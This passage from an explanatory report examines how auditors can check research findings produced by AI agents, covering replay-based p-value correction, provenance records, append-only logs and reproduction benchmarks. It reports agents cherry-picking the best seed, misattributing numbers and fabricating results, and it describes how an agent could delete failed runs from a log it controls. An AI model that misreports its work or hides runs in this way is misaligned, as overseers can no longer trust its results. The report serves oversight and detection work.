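2. Run the agent's saved program on every subsample, and sort the subsamples by whether its p-value is at most 0.0123 (favourable) or higher.
3. Give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent with the original prompt. Here there were 500 favourable subsamples and 500 others. Each copy describes the analysis it has chosen, and only then compares it with the original.
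4. Calculate the share of copies that chose the original analysis on favourable subsamples (a) and on the others (b).

The copies chose the original analysis on 79 of the 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and on 32 of the others (6.4%). The corrected p-value is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b) = (0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030.

The formula is Bayes' rule. If there is no real effect, a valid p-value of 0.0123 or lower turns up in 1.23% of datasets. But the agent is more likely to report this analysis on those datasets, so they make up about 3% of the cases it reports. If a and b were equal, the agent's choice to report wouldn't depend on the result, and the correction wouldn't change the p-value. Here the finding remained significant after the correction.

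In the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, which the researchers altered so that any effect would be false, it reduced the rate from 97% to 5.9%. The corrected rates are based on five false positives in 99 datasets and six in 102, so the true rates could be a few points higher or lower.

The correction makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance found the effect 79% of the time and the corrected test 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

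The method also requires that the people or countries in the data be independent of one another, and that nobody adjust the prompt after seeing results. The agent must also describe its analysis accurately, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". An auditor who suspects the agent of dishonesty can't assume this, and would have to use a separate model to compare the analyses.

The method also works only if the agent chooses the original analysis often enough to measure. With the open-ended prompt, the copies chose it on 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. For 19 of the 99 datasets, no copy chose it, so the method gave no corrected value and counted the result as not significant.

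The hardest condition to check is that the agent selects results the same way on a subsample as on the full data. The agent may notice a modest effect among 2,000 people but miss it among 200, and more replays can't fix this mismatch.

Cost is the main obstacle to replaying safety experiments. The most thorough version of the simulated test used 640 replays per finding, the immigration example 1,000 and the minimum-wage study 3,000. The paper gives no price. If a short data analysis cost $1 per session, 640 replays would cost $640. If each replay cost $18,000, the amount the weak-to-strong study spent on its search, the total would be about $11.5 million. Replay is therefore practical when an agent analyses a fixed dataset, such as stored answers, but not when each replay would involve new training.

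Agents' own corrections for multiple testing are no substitute for the replay method. In the simulated trials, three of the four agents adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, but they always returned the uncorrected p-value as the headline finding. The count of tests is also arbitrary. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while copies of it working on subsamples counted between 6 and 194. The replay method gave 0.053. An adjustment is valid only if it covers every analysis the agent might have reported on other data, and an agent can't list those from the analyses it ran.

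### Plans, logs, new seeds and replays

Safety researchers have an advantage over economists here because they can usually generate new data. The table compares four remedies for a case in which an agent trained 20 models with different seeds and reported only the best.

| Remedy | What the auditor gains | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | A plan that predates the results | Almost nothing | Plans that the agent registered and then dropped |
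| Complete run log | All 20 results | Almost nothing | Choices the agent made without running anything |
| Confirmation with new seeds | Results that nobody selected | Five training runs, for example | Faults in the code or grader |
| Replay | A corrected p-value | Hundreds of agent sessions | Misreported analyses |

Preregistration means recording the method, the number of seeds, the prompts, the grader and the main comparison before the experiment starts. It is easier to enforce with agents than with people, because a program can block training until there is a plan. An auditor can also check which files and results the agent had already read when it wrote the plan. Gunsilius and colleagues left the published studies' preregistered plans out of the agents' files, because they wanted to measure selective behaviour and the plans would have obstructed it.

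A full plan prevents the agent from following up anything unexpected. As a compromise, the agent can explore half the data and test one claim on the other half. Halving the final test from 400 prompts to 200 raises the sampling error of a 20% rate from 2.0 percentage points to 2.8.

In this example, a complete log would help the auditor most for the effort involved. The average of all 20 models would be about 30%, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, and the auditor would know at once that the training does nothing. The log also helps to catch numbers that an agent has attached to the wrong run. The training and scoring systems should write the log, because an agent that can delete failed runs can make 20 attempts look like one.

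If the agent has compared many methods, the average of all its runs doesn't measure how well the winning method performs. The auditor needs to retrain the winning method, unchanged, with new seeds. These runs give an unbiased estimate of its performance however long the agent searched. In Anthropic's study, five new seeds for each of the ten winning methods would take about 25 GPU-hours of training, compared with roughly 800 for the 1,601 original methods. New prompts and a different grader would also guard against a method that won by exploiting weaknesses in the old ones.

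The agent must report the confirmation whatever the result. In the running example, an average of five new models has a standard deviation of 2.4 points. An agent that repeated the confirmation ten times and reported only the best result would still make ineffective training appear to lower deception by 3.7 points on average.

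## Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it

An auditor can see from a complete run log how many models the agent trained, but not which of them produced the reported number. If the agent trained 20 models, "20% deceptive answers" could be the average, the result from the best seed, or a number the agent copied from a different experiment. A provenance record links each reported number to the code, data, seed, environment and run behind it, so the auditor can tell which it is. The table shows what the record could contain in the running example.

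| Field | Entry | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Deceptive answers after training, one model, 400 prompts | Whether the number measures what the sentence describes |
| Source | Run 14, results file, field "deceptive_rate_after" | Whether that field really contains 20% |
| Code | Commit (the identifier of one exact version) for training, grading and analysis | Whether the code matches the described method |
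| Data | Hashes of the training examples, in order, and of the prompts | Whether the agent added, dropped or changed examples |
| Seeds | Starting weights, data order, sampling of answers | Whether a same-seed re-run gives the same result |
| Environment | Lock file and container digest | Whether a default setting has changed since |
| Hardware | Type and number of GPUs, driver version | Whether to expect an exact match |
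| Models | Hashes of the original and trained weights; the grader's exact version and prompt | Whether someone swapped or updated a model |
| Raw outputs | All 400 answers and the grader's full replies | Whether the labels add up, and whether another grader agrees |
| Run list | Every run started, with its time, seed, status and result | Whether the agent picked the best of many |

Most of these entries are a line or two of text. The raw outputs take up the most space, but 400 answers of 300 tokens each come to only about half a megabyte. The run list is the hardest entry to trust, because an omitted run leaves no visible blank the way a missing seed does.

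### Real numbers in the wrong place

The source field addresses what seems to be the most common fault in agents' numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 published papers in the physical and computational sciences. A model grader passed 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. It rarely found outright cheating, and only 1% of its checks for hard-coded results failed. But 52% of its checks on whether the code matched the paper failed, as did 38% of those on whether the numbers could be traced. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

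The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six were in none of the available files. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. Agents had reported a standard deviation as an error rate, the baseline model's score as the new method's, and one seed's result as an average over three. One "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

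Even the six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented, because an agent may calculate a value while writing and never save it. The two labellers were members of the research team, though they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled. None of the papers reported a safety experiment, so the share could differ for safety experiments.

Searching the agent's files for the reported value is the obvious automatic check, but it accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other, because most of them did appear in the files. In the running example, a search for 0.2 might find another model's deception rate or a dropout setting.

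### Comparing the words around the number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the context. It collects every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported value, ignoring the agent's own prose and code. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each entry, such as the names of the file and field:

score = (words in common) / √(distinct words in the two contexts together × words around the reported number).

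One physics paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The checker's best match was a field called "half_chain_entropy_bits", which contained 0.87487 and scored 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best of those was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the checker's threshold of 0.12. The human labeller agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

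If a file contains many similar results under similar names, a wrong number can score well by luck. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper doesn't report. For a reported 20.0%, the decoys would be 19.0%, 19.2% and so on up to 21.0%, skipping 20.0%. The checker certifies a number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those (92%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%) were correct according to the human labels. This precision came from the context score. The decoys didn't improve it, but they do protect against invented numbers. When the researchers gave the checker values they knew were wrong, it accepted 19% of them using the context score alone and 1.3% when it also used the decoys.

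The tradeoff is low coverage: after adjusting for the sampling, the checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper. People could trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in the other, so failure to certify a number is not evidence that it is false. An auditor who rejected every uncertified number would be wrong more often than right. The checker misses many traceable numbers because a sentence that reports several results contains words about all of them, which lowers the score for each.

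A language model can help with the rest. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same excerpts as the human labellers, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Both methods accepted 52 of the numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable. An auditor could accept the numbers that both methods accept and have a person check the others, starting with any that neither method accepts.

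Asking a model grader for a verdict on the whole paper is less reliable. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared two graders' integrity checks on 30 papers, the second grader passed twice as many as the first. Seven papers failed with the first and passed with the second, and one did the reverse. On papers that a grader assessed more than once, it agreed with itself on at least 93% of the individual checks, but the two graders agreed on only 82%. Running either grader again would therefore not have revealed the problem. Both graders ranked the agents' developers in the same order, so their comparisons may be more trustworthy than their pass rates.

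A whole-paper grader also checks few numbers. The original grader made about 2.4 checks of this kind per paper and gave Claude Opus 5.5 nearly the same integrity score as one of OpenAI's agents. The checker certified 63% of that agent's numbers and 14% of Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 often puts many numbers in one sentence, which may account for some of the gap, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. Still, a grader that samples a few headline results could plausibly miss errors elsewhere.

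Research agents could make most of this tracing unnecessary. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that a program insert each number from the results file, so that the agent never retypes it. The agent could still point the program at the wrong field, but the auditor would see which field it had used.

### What agents keep and release

Few published systems come with the records this requires. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that do research with some autonomy. They found that 20 (83%) had released code, but only nine (38%) had released seeds or execution traces. They define a trace as the record of prompts, tool calls, models and outputs needed to reconstruct a run. According to their full list, three of the nine had released seeds, and two of those had also released traces.

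The counts are small and come from hand-picked systems, and Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs. Their finding about code and traces is still probably sound, because a second reader agreed with 90% of the labels for released material in a sample of ten systems, although that reader saw only abstracts.

In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Ruiying Chen (2025) tested what happens when record-keeping isn't enforced. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted eight short machine-learning tasks and claimed success on all of them, but Chen could verify none of the claims. A claim counted as verified only if MLflow, a common tool for tracking experiments, contained a finished run with the required files, and this version of the agent didn't have to use MLflow. The claims therefore lacked evidence, but the experiments didn't necessarily fail.

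EviBound adds two checks. Before a run, the agent must list the evidence it will produce, and the system rejects plans with missing fields or placeholders. After the run, a program looks up the run in MLflow and confirms that it finished and the files exist. With both checks, seven tasks passed and the system blocked one for a placeholder. The whole set took 26 minutes instead of 24, an overhead of about 8%.

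The evidence that both checks are necessary is weak. With only the second check, two of the eight tasks were counted as false claims, although the check had correctly blocked both. One table also shows five tasks passing where another shows six, and each version attempted each task only once.

EviBound's lookup would also miss most of the errors that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. It confirms that a run exists, but it checks numbers only if the plan requires it, and then only against a range. A real number from the wrong run would usually pass. In the example plan, any validation loss between 0 and 5 is accepted.

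### Who writes the record

All these checks depend on a complete and accurate record, but an agent can delete failed runs from a log it can edit. The table compares four ways to keep the record.

| Record | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent can edit | Nothing if the agent is dishonest, though they help to find honest mistakes | Almost none |
| Log that the platform writes | The agent can't hide or alter anything it does through the platform | All training and grading must go through the platform |
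| Signed or append-only log, with its latest hash held elsewhere | Nobody can change old entries unnoticed, including the platform's operator | Little computing, but a second organisation has to hold the hash |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on a genuine chip | Special hardware, and trust in its maker |

Append-only logs usually rely on a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical one, in which each entry contains a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and a hash of its own contents. Changing an old entry breaks every later link, but someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the hashes after it. They can also cut off the end. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log of 20 runs with the last ten removed looks like a complete log of ten.

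The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone else. A timestamping service can do part of this by signing the hash with the time, which proves the log existed by then. A second log under the same operator doesn't help much because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, the auditor still has to trust that operator.

Tamper-evident logging takes little computing. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) sets a target of less than a millisecond per event. *Agent Flight Recorder* does not aim for a complete record, however. It protects only the events that reach the recorder, so an agent can leave out a run by never reporting it.

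Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures can't show whether a log is complete. An agent that trains 20 models and logs 19 produces the same log, with equally valid signatures, as one that trains only those 19. No rule that uses only the log can distinguish the two cases, so the auditor needs a record from a source that the agent doesn't control.

An experiment in *Hearsay* (2026), which Zhao cites, supports this. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over that log detected none of them. A separate log outside the agent's software, containing every request to the language model and every reply, detected all 28. Entries found only in the separate log were omitted from the agent's log, and entries found only in the agent's log were fabricated or changed later. *Hearsay* also warns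 that most of what examiners cite from the separate log is the agent's own words. The log proves that the agent wrote them, but they may still be false.

The natural outside record of training runs is the job list of the scheduler that assigns GPUs. If the scheduler started 20 jobs and the agent's log contains 19, the log is missing a run. Even if every job is in the log, the auditor can't confirm that the log is complete without also knowing that the agent couldn't get GPUs anywhere else.

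UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce scientific papers, gives the platform an even larger role. After an agent submits its work, the platform deletes the agent's outputs and reruns the submitted code in a clean container without network access. The platform itself logs the timing, exit status and code hashes, and graders consider only the files from this second run. If an experiment costs too much to repeat, the platform could run the original this way, giving the auditor the same record without a second run.

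Hardware attestation is meant for outside auditors who distrust the company that owns the platform and so can't rely on its logs. The chip computes a hash of the program it is about to run and signs it with a key that the owner can't read, so an outsider can check which program ran. *NovaFabric* (2026) mentions Atlas, a system that combines such hardware with public logs to trace machine-learning pipelines. *Right to History* cites an overhead of about 4% for a log kept in trusted components, but that figure comes from a distributed computing service, and the overhead could be higher for training.

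Attestation doesn't solve the problem of missing runs either. A chip's attestation can verify run 14, but not what the company's other chips were doing at the time.

### What existing standards leave out

PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a vocabulary for records like these. It distinguishes entities such as files, activities such as training runs, and the people or programs responsible. An agent could use it to state that a results file came from run 14, which used a certain dataset. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes one extension, PROV-AGENT, which adds agents' interactions to the record. But PROV doesn't specify which runs to include or who has to write the entries.

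NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist about their code, data, settings, error bars and computing resources. Authors also state whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, which could reveal unreported runs. But the answers are self-reported and cover the paper as a whole rather than individual numbers. If an agent wrote the paper, its checklist answers could be as unreliable as the rest of the text.

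The Association for Computing Machinery awards badges to papers whose authors share their code and data, and a further badge if another team obtains the main results. Unlike the checklist, the badges involve an outside check. But they don't require a list of all runs, so an agent that reported the best of 20 seeds could earn one if a re-run with that seed reproduced the result exactly.

Official guidance in 2026 is still mostly in draft, and Zhao's review finds similar gaps in it. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft on documenting datasets and models, leaving whole AI systems to later work. Its August draft on evaluation warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, with duties starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The Act doesn't specify which records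 would settle a particular claim, and an agent that runs experiments inside a laboratory may not count as high-risk. International and European standards for AI logging were awaiting final approval in September.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, goes further and requires audit records that reveal tampering. The minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine what the action does. For a training run, that would be like recording "started training" without the data or the seed.

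Formats designed for research agents come closer. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes one that links each claim to an experiment and its raw outputs, and keeps the failed attempts that ordinary papers leave out. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which builds on this format, describes tags that separate human input, the model's proposals and work the agent executed. Each claim also comes with its conditions and the findings that would disprove it. But tools within the agent's own workflow write these records, so the records don't show any run that the agent leaves out.

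Ding and colleagues offer a checklist for reviewers that covers the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them, seeds or traces, independent reviewers, and timestamped hypotheses, but it doesn't specify who should keep the log. Zhao would require every deployment to name a second writer to record each important type of action, and to compare the two records routinely. For a research agent, the second writer could be the scheduler, which usually has a job list already.

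## Finding the cause when a re-run disagrees

If a re-run disagrees with the report, an auditor with a complete provenance record can look for the cause by combining the agent's stored files with new runs.

Suppose the auditor in the running example trains 20 models with new seeds, using newer software and a newer version of the grader. The models average 31% deceptive answers instead of the reported 20%. Under the prediction interval described earlier, the reported run and the average of the 20 re-runs should differ by at most 10.8 points, so the 11-point gap is slightly too large to explain by chance alone. The table lists seven possible causes, and several may apply at once.

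| Cause | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|
| Chance | The new models' rates vary widely, and some are close to 20% |
| Changed software or hardware | The agent's saved model scores differently on the new set-up, and usually so does the untrained model |
| Changed grader | The agent's stored answers get different labels |
| Undescribed step | The agent's code gives the reported result, but new code written from the description doesn't |
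| Auditor's error | The auditor also fails to reproduce a result known to be right |
| Selection | The run list contains runs that the report leaves out, and the reported run is the best |
| False reporting | The stored labels don't add up to the reported number, or no recorded run produced it |

The last two traces are visible only in the logs. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes how the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. The agents made up results when experiments went badly, and they repeated an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome. Shah said that finding this took "a lot of sleuthing".

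### Replacing one stage at a time

Once a recount of the agent's stored labels has confirmed the 20%, the auditor replaces one stage at a time, starting with the last:

1. Grade the agent's stored answers with the new grader. The rate is 24%.
2. Generate new answers from the agent's trained weights with the new software, and grade them with the new grader. The rate is 25%.
3. Retrain the model on the new set-up with the agent's code, data and seed. The rate is 26%.
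4. Train models with new seeds. They average 31%.

Each increase is one stage's share of the 11-point gap. The last column gives the standard deviation that noise alone could produce in each share, based on the noise levels from earlier sections.

| Stage replaced | Share of the gap, in points | Noise in the share, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 4 | up to 2.3 |
| Software that generates answers | 1 | up to 3.0 |
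| Training with the same seed | 1 | about 3.1 |
| Seed | 5 | 5.5 |

Starting at the end makes sense because the first two replacements require no training and cost only a few dollars. If the new grader had scored the stored answers at 30%, the auditor would have found the cause of most of the gap for almost nothing.

The shares explain the gap, but to tell whether the training works, the auditor also needs the untrained model's rate from a reference run. If that rate rises from 30% to 35% on the new set-up, the training still lowers deception, but by about 4 points instead of the reported 10. If it stays at 30%, the training doesn't help.

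### How far to trust the shares

The total gap is at least twice as large as its noise, but none of the four shares is. An auditor who reported that "the software caused 1 point" would not have enough evidence, because chance routinely produces a difference of that size.

The auditor can easily measure some of the shares more precisely. If the old grader is still available, grading the stored answers ten times with each grader would reduce the noise in the first share to about 0.7 points. The second share is harder to measure precisely, because the agent's stored answers are a single sample and the auditor can generate more only by restoring the old set-up. For the third, the auditor can compare the hashes of the old and new weights. If they match, the two models are identical, and the 1-point difference comes entirely from sampling and grading. If they don't match despite deterministic settings,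 the auditor can narrow the dispute to a single operation, as described earlier.

The shares also depend on the order in which the auditor makes the replacements. Suppose the agent's model phrases its deceptions subtly, so that only the new grader detects some of them, while the models with new seeds deceive openly and both graders detect that equally well. The same 11 points then divide differently if the auditor changes the grader last.

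| Stage replaced | Share if the grader changes first | Share if the grader changes last |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 4 | 0 |
| Software | 1 | 1 |
| Training with the same seed | 1 | 1 |
| Seed | 5 | 9 |

Both columns are correct. Four of the points come from the combination of this grader with this model, so they can't be attributed to any single stage. The auditor can check for such an effect by also grading the new models' answers with the old grader, which requires no extra training.

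The seed's share of the disagreement is the hardest to interpret because it could reflect luck or selection. The agent's seed gave a rate five points below the average for new seeds. An honest agent that trained only one model could easily have been this lucky, since a difference at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about 18% of the time. But an agent that trained three models and reported only the best would be expected to beat the average by a similar amount, 4.6 points. Only a run list that the agent doesn't control can distinguish the two cases.

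Selection can also affect the earlier shares. An agent that reports its lowest measured rate is partly selecting a lucky sample of answers, and that luck disappears when the auditor generates new answers from the same weights. The best of 20 useless models would score about 10 points too low, and about 1.4 of those points would disappear at this step. The auditor could mistake that 1.4-point change for an effect of the new software. If the rate rose by ten points at this step, more than three times the noise, and the untrained model's rate hadn't moved, the auditor would have to consider whether someone had edited the stored answers.

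### Steps missing from the description

These four replacements all use the agent's code, so they can't expose a step that the code performs but the report omits. Finding such a step requires rebuilding the experiment from the report's description. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, notes that replicating a paper typically reveals details the paper didn't specify.

Such gaps are common in papers by human researchers. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 87 papers with their released code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, most of them missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. Machine-learning researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect. That rate doesn't account for discrepancies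 the agent missed.

*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes an audit that included re-running experiments. The review company SAI had agents check the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight. One paper's selling point was that its method trained just 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% of the released model's parameters had been trained. An auditor who wrote new code from that paper would have run a different experiment from the one that produced the released model.

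A condition can also go unmentioned because nobody knows it matters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. As in earlier studies of emergent misalignment, the model began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers then trained it on safe financial advice, and about 40 examples removed most of the misalignment. A second round of training on risky advice didn't bring the misalignment back, which suggested a little safe data could protect a model against later bad data.

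They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the two sets similar in length, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. Two auditors working from the description "safe financial advice, then risky financial advice" could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, each with correct code, because one wrote longer safe answers.

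The study used one base model and eight test questions, with no mention of repeats with new seeds, so chance may account for part of the change. According to the abstract, the rapid recovery itself also largely disappeared once the lengths matched, but the text includes no numbers for this. Still, the case shows why an agent should release its exact training data. An auditor could then run the same code on the agent's data and on newly written data, and a difference between the results would suggest that the data caused the disagreement.

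### Errors by the auditor

An auditor's own mistakes may be the most common cause of failed re-runs, at least when the auditor is an AI agent. The best evidence comes from RECLAIM, the reproduction benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues. Four agents each tried once, with limited GPU time, to reproduce one preset result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. They succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. A language model read the transcripts and classified what happened in each.

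| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran a faithful experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Couldn't build or install the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
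| Copied a number from the released files | 9 |
| Not classified | 28 |

The first row is one short of 73 because one successful attempt is classified under the wrong released file. Among the 299 classified failures, 223 (75%) ended without a faithful test of the claim. Some of these weren't the agents' fault. For seven papers, a setting in the released files contradicted the paper, and some software packages weren't available for the researchers' type of processor.

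Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so lack of computing power wasn't the main problem. Agents ran the authors' own main script in 58 of 73 successful attempts, compared with 160 of 299 failed ones. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they first checked part of it against a number in the paper, which any auditor could also do.

The 76 faithful experiments with results outside the tolerance are the cases most like the running example. Salunkhe and colleagues say they can't separate agents' errors from variation between seeds and hardware, because nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers. Running each of the 76 experiments five more times would have shown how much of the disagreement chance could explain. At the average GPU cost per attempt, those runs would have cost about $3,600, though complete experiments probably cost more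 than the average. For comparison, all the attempts in the study cost $4,835, or $66 per confirmed reproduction.

The costs are low because of the targets chosen. For complete papers, the median cost of a full reproduction in SAI's audit was about $8,900, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026).

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reproduced every result in *CORE-Bench* three times by hand before giving the tasks to agents. The agents' answers had to fall within a 95% prediction interval based on those three runs. Because the researchers already knew that the code worked, they could count a failure against the agent. But the benchmark could include only results that people had managed to reproduce, and an auditor of a new claim doesn't know whether it can be reproduced.

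RECLAIM left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best available agents may make fewer mistakes than the ones it tested. Training may help too. Hughes reports that a 27-billion-parameter agent trained on replication tasks outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on new ones, according to an automated grader.

### When auditors disagree with each other

Hugging Face's public challenge, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), invited anyone to have a coding agent reproduce ICML papers between 15 July and 2 August and publish a logbook of its work. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one refuted or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

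Two logbooks can lead to opposite verdicts without anyone having made a mistake, because they may cover different cases. An unofficial count found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and refuted in another. One was a mathematical result for a range of values that included the endpoint, 2/3. A participant called ProCreations tested the endpoint and found that the result failed there. Another participant found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. Each verdict fitted the evidence in its own logbook, but only ProCreations had tested the endpoint, which decided the claim.

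In other logbooks, agents barely tested the claims. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, an agent checked whether a model solved more problems when given several attempts, and called this a faithful stand-in for claims about reasoning better and using less computation. Extra attempts can't show whether a new method reduces the computation needed for each answer. The agent did at least label its tests as small-scale. The challenge's rules, in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, require agents to label reduced experiments "toy" and not to present them as full reproductions.

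The organisers re-verified every refutation from the automated judge, according to Salunkhe and colleagues, and Abid reports that some were wrong. Others held up, including refutations of a flawed theorem about robustness and of a paper whose code used a different training objective from the one in its text. Several authors confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers. The organisers also found counterexamples that appear only in long experiments and that shorter tests had missed, so a re-run that confirms a result can also be wrong.

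### The burden of proof

A failed re-run is stronger evidence against a claim when the auditor rarely fails to reproduce sound claims. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being unsound, and an unsound claim would pass a re-run 5% of the time. The best agent in RECLAIM reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights. If all those papers were sound, the agent fails on 59% of sound claims, and its failure should raise the chance that the claim is unsound from 20% to only 29%. A failure by an auditor who reproduces 95% of sound claims should raise it to 83%.

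A successful re-run by either auditor is strong evidence for the claim. It lowers the doubt to 3% if the auditor is the weaker one and to about 1% if it is the stronger one. An error-prone auditor is therefore useful for confirming claims, but its failure to reproduce a result shouldn't be enough to refute one.

The auditor should have to show that the re-run could have succeeded before its failure counts against the claim. In the running example, the auditor would start with the reference run. The auditor should also have tested the claim as stated, at the stated scale, with a tolerance that allows for noise. A failure without these checks should be treated as a problem with the re-run. If a second auditor with separately written code finds the same disagreement, the first auditor is much less likely to have made an error.

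Once the auditor has met these conditions, the agent has to explain the gap by naming a difference that someone can test, as Rao and colleagues did when they made their answers the same length. "The auditor used different software" isn't enough if the reference run shows no shift. If restoring the condition restores the result, the claim holds in a narrower form, such as "this training lowers deception when the safe examples are long".

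Missing files make the cause harder to find. Four papers in SAI's audit depended on models that their providers had retired, so nobody can repeat those experiments, but that isn't evidence that the results were right or wrong. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* is stricter, arguing that a paper others can't reproduce without the authors' code may have failed to capture what made the method work. This standard is harsh on a human author with a page limit, but it is fairer to a research agent, which can save its code, data and outputs with almost no effort. If an agent's result can't be repeated because the agent kept no records, the auditor should treat it as unconfirmed, though not as false.

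How a developer should respond to a failed re-run depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose one agent reports that a training method makes models safer, another reports that a different method makes them more deceptive, and neither result is reproduced when each experiment is re-run once. The developer should stop relying on the first claim until someone finds the cause of the disagreement. But the same evidence isn't enough to dismiss the second claim, because the re-run might have failed only because the auditor installed the wrong software, and the developer could end up using a dangerous method.
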